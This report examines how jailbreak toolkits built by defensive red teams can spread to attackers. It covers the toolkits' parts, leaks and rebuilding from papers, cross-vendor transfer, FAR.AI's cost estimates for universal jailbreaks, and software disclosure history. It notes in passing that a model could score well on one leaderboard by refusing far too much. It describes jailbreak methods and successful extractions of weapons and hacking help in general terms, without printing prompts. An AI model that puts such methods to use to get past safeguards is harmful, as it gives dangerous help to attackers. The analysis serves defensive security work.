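# Managing the proliferation risk of jailbreak toolkits built by defensive red teams

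## What jailbreak toolkits are and why defenders build them

A jailbreak toolkit is software that automatically runs large numbers of tests to see whether a user can get dangerous help from an AI model despite its maker's attempts to prevent this. The software writes prompts or takes them from a stored collection, sends them to the model, scores the answers and logs the results. AI companies, government evaluators, security firms and university groups build toolkits to find weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. But the software works the same way for anyone who runs it. Its makers may publish it, a thief may copy it, or a competent programmer may rebuild it from a research paper, and anyone who obtains it can use it on another company's model. The proliferation risk is that toolkits will spread from the defenders who built them to people who want the dangerous answers.

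A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Companies train their models to refuse malicious requests, and many also filter what users type and what the model replies. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests. Other testers use the term more loosely, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are not strictly comparable.

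A red team is a group that attacks a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its weaknesses. One of the best known works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture. The team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The effort required varies greatly. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first of two leading systems released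 six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second.

### The parts of a toolkit

Toolkits differ more in terminology than in design. Garak, a scanner that the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains, is a useful example because NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes each of its components, and most of them have counterparts in other toolkits.

Garak has more than 190 attack methods, called "probes", which test for data leaks and false statements as well as jailbreaks. Some probes send fixed prompts and others adapt during the test. Separate plug-ins can paraphrase, encode or translate a prompt before it is sent. Other toolkits use a second AI model to carry out the attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used one of these, HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian institute AI4I, to run four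 families of attack against two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests.

Defenders want a wide range of jailbreak methods so that their tests cover more attacks. They also want the methods well organised, because informal collections lead different organisations to test different things, as the benchmarking consortium MLCommons complains. A method's usefulness to an attacker depends on its form. A fixed prompt can be used immediately but loses value when a company trains its model against it. A method that searches for new prompts costs more to run and takes more skill to set up, but the attacker can run it again after the company patches its model.

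The controller matches prompts to targets, repeats them and retries failed runs. It makes a defender's tests repeatable by others, but also lets an attacker keep trying with little labour. Such persistence is conspicuous because a provider can spot a long series of refused requests from one account, and some providers try to detect and ban malicious users.

Connectors link the toolkit to the system under test. The page for another widely used toolkit, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, lists connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and about a dozen others. Connectors are probably the safest part of a toolkit to release, since providers already publish instructions for connecting to their models. They save a defender some days of work, but less for an attacker who already has one model in mind.

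The automatic judge scores tens of thousands of answers, which nobody could do by hand. In an automated search, its scores also guide the attacking model towards a successful attack, so an attacker running such a search needs a judge as much as a defender does. Most judges measure whether the model complied, not whether the answer was correct or whether a novice could follow it, and AISI warns that its own compliance scores have this limit. A judge that experts had calibrated to recognise a correct weapons protocol would be much more sensitive than the usual kind, because it would contain some of the knowledge the safeguards are meant to protect.

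Toolkits also keep records of their attacks. Garak writes a "hit log" of the attempts that succeeded. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) describes a tool of the same name from the security firm SpecterOps, which saves the original request, the final prompt, the model's configuration, the response and the score together. Defenders can send these records to the model's developer as evidence and rerun the attacks to test the fix. Attack records can also serve as training data. *Mozilla protected your data; now we protect your LLM* (McBride) describes a small detection model that Mozilla trained on real attacks from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

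The record is usually the part of the toolkit that an attacker can use most immediately. Someone with a prompt that worked last week needs no software, no judge and no understanding of why it worked. AISI's two timings give a rough idea of how much time this saves. The test that needed only a publicly known weakness took ten minutes, while the one that required the team to invent a new attack took seven hours. The ready-made method surely explains some of this fortyfold gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the two systems also had different safeguards.

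A summary report, such as a table of success rates by model and attack type, lets a defender compare products and decide what to fix. An attacker can learn from it which model to try first, but still has to find a prompt that works.

### Who holds what in late 2026

The open toolkits are quick to download. The table gives their licences, versions and GitHub stars. Users of the code-hosting site star projects to bookmark them, so stars measure interest more than use. Most of the figures come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which lists them as of 9 November. The garak and PyRIT versions come from the projects' own pages in December, by which time both projects had released newer versions than those listed in November.

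| Toolkit | Maker | Licence | Version | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promptfoo | OpenAI (since 2026) | MIT | 0.125.1 | 26,998 |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 | 9,967 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 | 4,777 |
| Inspect | UK AISI | MIT | 0.3.288 | 3,209 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | 0.1.35 | 1,008 |
| 0DIN Scanner | Mozilla | Apache 2.0 | 1.4.1 or later | 544 (June) |

Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. Inspect is a general framework for evaluating models, and AgentDojo is an academic benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The other four are closer to full jailbreak toolkits.

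PyRIT, one of the older toolkits, began in 2022 as a set of internal scripts, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft (2024) released it to the public on 22 February 2024. By November 2025 it also powered a commercial product, the red-teaming agent that Microsoft (2025) announced in its Foundry development platform.

Promptfoo has the largest following. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, report a user base of more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Those numbers include people who use it for ordinary quality testing, so the number who use it for red teaming is smaller, but unknown. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, and the project's page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, still open source and still able to test rival companies' models. OpenAI's documentation page *Red teaming* directs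 readers to promptfoo for open-source work and restricts OpenAI's own hosted red-teaming service to assets that the customer owns or has express authority to test. OpenAI can enforce that rule on its own servers, but it has no comparable control over a copy of promptfoo on someone's laptop.

Mozilla's release is the most instructive of the four because it shows which part of its stock one holder released. Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, runs the bug bounty and built its scanner on garak. It open-sourced the code in the week of 23 March 2026 and launched it more widely on 9 April, according to hunted.space's *Mozilla 0DIN AI Scanner* (2026). Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a package made up of the scanner, 179 "community probes" in 35 families, and six bounty-programme probes that Mozilla named for the first time.

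The 179 probes are less significant than the six bounty probes because, according to the scanner's documentation from 0DIN, they come from garak's library, which was already public. Mozilla added a friendlier interface, scheduled scans and the six bounty probes, each of which had worked against production systems. Mozilla says they worked "before we closed the loop", which leaves unclear whether every affected company had a fix in place. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 more probes before public disclosure, and 0DIN advertises more than 20,000 in total. Even allowing for different ways of counting a probe, Mozilla has published only a small fraction of what its researchers found.

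Mozilla's reasons for releasing the 0DIN scanner openly were partly principled and partly commercial. It argued that keeping the tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". 0DIN wrote in its release post that the free scanner delivers its stream of new findings, and that it chose the Apache licence to get the scanner running in as many places as possible. 0DIN also contributed scoring modules to garak and PyRIT the same week, so material moves fairly freely between the open toolkits.

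The size of private collections is harder to estimate. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equal to running one NVIDIA A100 chip for about eighty years. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from GPT-Red, the company's automated red-teaming model. Neither the computing time nor these results show how many working prompts the searches produced.

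Evaluators hold their own attack libraries. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known attack techniques, and kept some attacks out of its public testing. AISI has its custom algorithm, and gained some of its experience through unusually privileged access. For one round of testing, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with certain guardrails removed, and a view of its safety monitors' internal reasoning. Attacks developed with that kind of help could be more valuable to a thief than anything in an open repository, and more specific to one company. Competition organisers also hold attacks. AISI and the security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest in attacking AI agents, and AISI later tested models against attacks selected from the entries. The vendor Dreadnode, which the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November 2026, offers more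 than 70 attack strategies and 600 ways of transforming a prompt.

### Why defenders automate

Testing a model by hand is easy at first. A tester pastes in a prompt, changes the wording, and saves a screenshot. Gupta complains that this breaks down as soon as anyone needs to repeat the test. Ten harmful requests across twenty techniques make two hundred combinations, and each needs several tries because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. At garak's default of five answers per prompt, even this small test produces a thousand answers to read. The tester also needs to try each request without the jailbreak as a baseline, because a model that answers the plain request has a problem other than vulnerability to jailbreaks.

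All of that is for one version of one model. When a developer retrains the model, or a deployer (an organisation that offers a model to its own users) rewrites the standing instructions, the earlier results no longer apply. The newer version is not necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Garak's documentation includes a small example in which ChatGPT was much more susceptible to one class of attack than an older, weaker GPT-3 model.

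Defenders keep their old attacks and run them again. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra, it retested the model against jailbreaks from previous testing periods and then against its newest automated attackers. For GPT-5.6, it promised to run automated red teaming throughout deployment and to reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak. A careful developer therefore ordinarily has a stored library of working attacks, which is also the tool of theirs that an attacker would most like to have. Deleting each prompt after the fix would remove that target, but the developer could then no longer use the prompt to check that the fix survived the next update.

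Automation doesn't remove the need for human experts. Microsoft presented PyRIT as a way to automate tedious work and show experts where to look, and said manual red teaming was still necessary. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak also took expert effort.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software exploit

Much of the argument about toolkits borrows from computer security, where people have published attack tools for decades, but the comparison needs some care because jailbreaks can't be patched the way ordinary software flaws can. The 0DIN scanner had one such software flaw. releasealert.dev's *0din-ai/ai-scanner* records a vulnerability, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, that let an attacker run code remotely. It affected versions from 1.0.0 until 1.4.1, and installing version 1.4.1 removes it.

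Developers fix a jailbreak by lowering the rate at which it succeeds, because a language model has no faulty line of code to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that these models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses can be hard to pin down and still easy to exploit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got through. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can retry. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 83% (1 − 0.915²⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because some requests may fail every time and the provider may ban the account first, but the weakness would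 remain.

A fix may also stop the reported attack but miss similar ones. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, and AISI expected further work to find similar ones. Sources disagree about how hard it is to block related attacks as well. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims could be true of different classes of jailbreaks.

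A second difference is that one method may affect many vendors. An exploit for one company's browser generally doesn't work on another's unless they share code, but jailbreaks exploit behaviors common to models from different companies. Of the 31 public disclosures in 0DIN's site index, 29 have "Multiple Model" in the title, though 0DIN chooses what to publish, so the sample may not be representative. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, concludes that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. If a researcher reports a method to one company and publishes it after that company's fix, it may still work on the other companies' models.

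The third difference is that the maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can release a safer version but cannot patch or recall the copies people already have. Someone running a copy can switch off any filters around it and, instead of using a jailbreak, can alter the model itself with a refusal-removal tool. Davies (2025) estimates in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight systems are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is out, but for open-weight models that secrecy has no natural end date. A published jailbreak keeps working on the old copies for as long as anyone has them, although people who hold the weights have less need of it.

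## How toolkits reach attackers and work on other companies' models

A toolkit can reach attackers when its makers publish it, when someone steals it, sells it or finds it exposed online, when staff or contractors take it with them, or when a reader rebuilds it from a published description. Its makers can almost never get every copy back. If they know which prompts have leaked, they can sometimes make the copies less useful by reporting those prompts to AI companies.

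### The routes out

An organisation that publishes a toolkit chooses what goes into it, as Mozilla did when it released six of its bounty probes and kept most of its collection private. Once the code is online, the organisation can hardly withdraw it, because the MIT and Apache licences let anyone pass copies on. Deleting the original repository would remove only the most convenient place to download the toolkit. The organisation can still stop adding new attacks and let the old copies go out of date.

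Some organisations publish part of their work and share the rest privately. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, leaves operational details out of its public version. AI companies received the unredacted version before release. FAR.AI now offers it to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers who fill in a form with their name, organisation and intended use. The form keeps casual readers out, but each approved request puts another copy on a computer that FAR.AI doesn't control, so keeping the full report secret depends on the security of everyone who has it.

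A thief can take much more than a publisher would release, including the attack library, the records of successful attempts and any specially calibrated judge. The holder, its hosting provider and any partner with a copy are in the best position to prevent this. An intruder may get in through the toolkit itself. For example, the severe flaw in Mozilla's scanner would have let an intruder run code on the machine hosting it. A careless employee can also expose the same material, for example by making a private repository public.

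Copying a toolkit leaves the original in place, so the holder may never notice the theft. If it does, it can use its records to identify which prompts to report to the affected companies. A stolen search method is harder to neutralise because it can produce new prompts that nobody has on record.

Such losses are well known in ordinary computer security. Intruders stole the security company FireEye's red-team tools in 2020, and criminals use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool. None of the works discussed so far documents a comparable theft, leak or illicit sale of an AI red team's tools, but none of them investigated the question, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

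Employers can limit which files staff and contractors may download, but they can't take back what people have learned. FAR.AI's tests give a rough idea of how much that knowledge improves attacks. Its software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of 67 techniques, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations from the same stock. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer did better mostly by concentrating on a small set of effective techniques. Notes on those preferences would probably fit on a page or two, and a scan of outgoing files would be unlikely to catch them.

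A contractor who sees only one component can take less. FAR.AI had experts from two outside companies, Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra, check whether 180 of its harmful test requests were scientifically sound and clearly malicious. According to Timm and colleagues, the review covered the requests but not the attacks. Someone who copied the requests would still need a way to get a model to answer them.

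A vendor that sells a toolkit can choose its customers, but its control after the sale depends on where the software runs. The vendor can log tests and close accounts if the toolkit runs on its own servers, although it can't recover prompts and transcripts that customers have already saved. If customers install the software themselves, the vendor has little control beyond the contract. Some subscriptions, such as 0DIN's, give customers attacks that are still secret, so a break-in at any customer could expose them early. A thief or a criminal service selling the same material would have no reason to check its customers.

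Attackers can reconstruct a toolkit without access to the maker's computers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of about 28 minutes each, eight of them using only the paper that described the attack. The researchers also published their own code. Authors can prevent reconstruction by leaving essential details out of a paper, but only before they publish it. The companies whose models power the coding agents could refuse such work, though that would also hinder researchers who rebuild attacks to test defences.

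Withholding code therefore delays attackers less than it used to. When rebuilding an attack took a skilled programmer days or weeks, an author could publish the idea, keep the code and expect some delay before anyone misused it. Now the delay may be shorter than an afternoon, although the average covers all 30 attacks, and the eight without code may have taken longer. This applies only to methods that someone has described, and an agent can't recover from a paper the thousands of working prompts that a company has collected privately. The case for keeping undescribed methods and private prompts secret is as strong as before, but publishing a full description and withholding only the code is now much harder to justify.

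### Why attacks carry over between companies

Pointing a toolkit at another company's model usually takes little more than changing the connector. Whether its attacks still work depends on how similar the models are and on what each company has patched.

Developers teach models to refuse largely by training them on examples of harmful requests, and no set of examples covers every form a request can take. Timm and colleagues explain that some techniques work by putting a request into a form on which the model has had less safety training. Companies that use similar training methods tend to leave similar gaps, so an attack developed on one model may also work on another, which researchers call transfer.

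The idea behind an attack transfers better than its exact wording. FAR.AI expected widely circulated prompts to do badly because companies patch them, so it usually wrote new versions that used the same mechanism. Some of these techniques raised the success rate across models and types of harm, while others helped only in some settings. The red-teamer didn't tailor the 500 chosen combinations to any particular model, but hundreds of them were universal jailbreaks for each of two companies' models, and none were for the other two companies' models.

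A deployer that builds a product on another company's model inherits these weaknesses unless it adds its own protection. An attacker may therefore be able to use one jailbreak on a chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer-service tool that share an underlying model. A fix from the model's maker helps all three if their deployers move to the new version.

Companies patch jailbreaks unevenly, sometimes even from one of their own models to the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct harmful request. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on every request without modification. The attempt took about fifteen minutes.

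Other patches cover only some subjects. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. The developer may have concentrated on biology because the possible harm is greatest there, but the test can't establish the reason.

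One reason for the unevenness is that good safeguards take time to build. The strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested appear to come from more than a year's work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Another reason is that companies don't always hear about the flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

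Some toolkits can also become stronger without any change to their code, because they use a second AI model to write the attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They found that more capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Someone with an old copy of such a toolkit could therefore improve it by switching to a newer open-weight model.

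### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 to measure the differences between companies' safeguards. It used several hundred thousand prompts to test the flagship models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

Most of the toolkit's 67 techniques came from published papers, public code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others reinforce, disguise or follow up the request. Together they allow more than 100 million distinct attacks, too many to run, so FAR.AI tested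 the 1,000 random combinations and the red-teamer's 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI prepared them using models that an attacker could also obtain. It wrote many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and rated them with open-weight models, because closed models often refused to do the rating.

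Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, it went on to a second round of 24 different requests with the same pass mark. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain and applied FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak. The early rounds reduced the amount of testing because most attacks dropped out after eight requests.

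| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search | Stricter estimate, by domain (excluding biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |

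The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The 63 it found for Grok 4.5 averaged $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700. For cyberattacks alone, the average was $24. This can be lower than the overall average because the overall count includes each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several domains.

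*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack as working "across every domain we tested". Timm and colleagues count any jailbreak that passes in at least one domain, and random search found no biology jailbreaks on any of the four models.

The simple average also understates the attacker's costs because it counts ten small variations on one idea as ten discoveries. The stricter estimate discounts near-duplicates and assumes that the attacker tests each promising jailbreak on about a hundred requests to confirm that it is reliable. This raises the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $24 to $206. Cyber changes from the model's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which random search succeeded, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay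 even more, between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and up to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that FAR.AI tried.

FAR.AI found no jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,000 figure is a minimum cost, estimated with a statistical rule for experiments with no successes. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would work, so an attacker should expect to need more than 300 tries. FAR.AI multiplied a minimum number of tries, calculated in this way, by the cost of testing each attack. It gives the same minimum of $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the figure depends more on how long FAR.AI searched than on how strong a particular model is. The true cost could be far higher, or a universal jailbreak of this type might not exist.

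FAR.AI's automated judge may also have undercounted biology jailbreaks. It rarely reported a false success, but when members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed biology successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no biology jailbreaks on the two weaker models, although the ten for Grok 4.3 show that the threshold could be reached. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI look firmer on this point, because the red team found no successful jailbreaks when it read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

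Timm and colleagues list other limits. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. They sent requests to the models through the companies' programming interfaces and did not test AI agents that act over many steps. The outside experts disagreed more about the chemistry and explosives requests, some of which could have legitimate uses.

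FAR.AI's largest omission was adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. It left them out because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that this was not the hardest possible test. Other testers have got further against OpenAI's models, as AISI did with its universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

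FAR.AI held some attacks back from testing. It also kept the unredacted transcripts of successful jailbreaks out of the public report and gave them only to the affected companies, but it published the models' names and prices.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets Version 1.0 if its maker has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards and no known or easily discoverable form of the listed attacks reliably extracts usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any frontier developer could meet this standard, because other developers already run the necessary defences and have described them publicly. It recommends several layers of protection, including monitors on a model's reasoning or internal signals and independent filters on inputs and outputs. It also recommends testing combinations of attacks, since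 blocking each technique separately may not block attacks that combine them.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A failure means attacks that take few resources and come mostly from public sources still work. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks or to techniques that aren't on the list. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

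### Results since July

FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. Its July prices are already for an earlier generation of OpenAI and Google models, but results from other tests suggest that safeguards remain uneven.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chemical weapons estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. These percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's prices because Gray Swan measures single attempts and draws its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. They show that a gap remained on this test, but not whether Google has closed the one FAR.AI found.

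Open-weight models have done much worse. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 9 November in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they reused one short piece of text.

More comparisons are coming. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index also measures whether models still answer harmless questions. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't, so a company could do well on it by making its model refuse far too much.

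### What a leaked toolkit would be worth

FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they are estimates of what an attacker would pay after a leak. Without a leak, the attacker would also have to collect the techniques, write the software and build a judge. That work used to be a substantial obstacle, but a toolkit made mostly from public techniques is now fairly easy to imitate, and agents can rebuild individual attacks from papers.

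To judge the danger of a leaked toolkit, a company has to test it on other companies' models as well as its own. Even if a test on Claude Fable 5 turns up no universal jailbreak, an attacker who spent $1,000 on that model without success could switch to Grok 4.5 and expect to find one for another $58, or to Gemini 3.1 Pro for another $278. The leak can still be dangerous because the attacker needs only one weakly defended model that is capable enough.

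These dollar figures cover the companies' charges for processing text, but not labour or the accounts an attacker might lose. At FAR.AI's random success rates, an attacker would expect to try about 16 attacks on Grok 4.5, or 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, before finding a universal one. Screening each attack on 40 openly dangerous requests, as FAR.AI did, would mean sending around 640 requests to Grok or 2,200 to Gemini. A watchful provider could ban the attacker long before the search ended.

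A leaked record of successful attacks would spare an attacker the search and most of this exposure, though the savings depend on the target. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 saves perhaps $58 to $206 in search costs, so keeping it secret achieves little unless the company fixes it soon. One for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would save more than $14,000 of random search, or many hours of an expert's time. Secrecy therefore matters most for attacks on the best-defended models, and evaluators with privileged access are among the people most likely to have them.

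An attacker who chooses a model for its weaker safeguards may have to accept a less capable model. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, allowed help with developing software exploits. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Losing access to the strongest models would hurt an attacker who needs their hacking ability, but it would matter much less to someone whose question a weaker model can answer correctly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also their makers' flagship models when FAR.AI tested them.

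## What publishing exploits did in software security

Software researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish security flaws, and several have counted attacks before and after publication. An exploit is code or a set of instructions that uses a flaw to attack a system. A patch is the vendor's fix for the flaw. The counts suggest fairly consistently that attacks come sooner when an exploit appears before the patch. They are much weaker evidence of how many attacks publication adds in total. Only some of the lessons apply to jailbreaks.

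### From secrecy to deadlines

Originally, researchers who found a flaw had little choice but to tell the vendor privately and wait. A vendor that ignored the report faced no consequences, because its customers didn't know about the flaw. Some researchers protested by posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code and often before a patch existed. This became known as full disclosure. Its supporters knew that attacks would increase, and *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) observes that they were counting on this to make vendors patch. Opponents objected that customers would suffer the attacks in the meantime.

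The pressure seems to have worked to some extent. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites earlier work by Arora and others that found vendors released patches sooner when a flaw became public early. It also cites a theoretical paper that concluded neither secrecy nor instant publication was best, and that a well-chosen delay could push vendors to patch in time.

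Coordinated disclosure puts that compromise into practice. The researcher tells the vendor first and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a deadline early. It announced in a message to Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thought this was too long to leave users uninformed. He told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

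CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule, but it allows earlier or later publication in some cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw or when the fix requires a change to an established standard.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Since 2021, if a vendor meets the deadline, the team has waited up to 30 more days to publish the technical details, so that customers can install the patch. The latest change to the policy took effect on 29 July 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds technical details and proof-of-concept code, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability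 announcements*.

The early notices are meant to shorten a delay in the supply chain. Willis (2025) of Project Zero explains that after a chip maker sends a fix to a phone maker, the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone maker passes the fix on and the owner installs it. The notices began as a trial, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows that the trial was still running in November 2026.

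Other organisations choose different deadlines. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, gives vendors 120 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. It also treats any published patch as a public disclosure, because an attentive attacker can work out from the patch what was wrong.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2018, gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and publishing advisories. It doesn't set a single deadline, so the length of an embargo still depends on who found the flaw and what they can negotiate.

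### What attackers did after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tried to measure how much disclosure harmed users. They analysed traffic to and from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly anything they receive is suspicious. The traffic was recorded over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers matched it to attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen flaws, some of them still secret. They compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on secret ones, to avoid mistaking a general rise in hacking for an effect of publication.

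On this comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, but that figure is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods and depends entirely on the first three. Those three range from about 1.7 to 2.6, with standard errors of around 2, while the other five average roughly zero. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. When Arora and colleagues used a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, the effect of publication fell to 0.11 attacks per machine per day.

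The same study suggests that patches also help attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, and 40 days after when there was no patch. For flaws that were already public, one estimate of the overall effect of patching is 0.48 fewer attacks per machine per day, and the other is 0.17 more.

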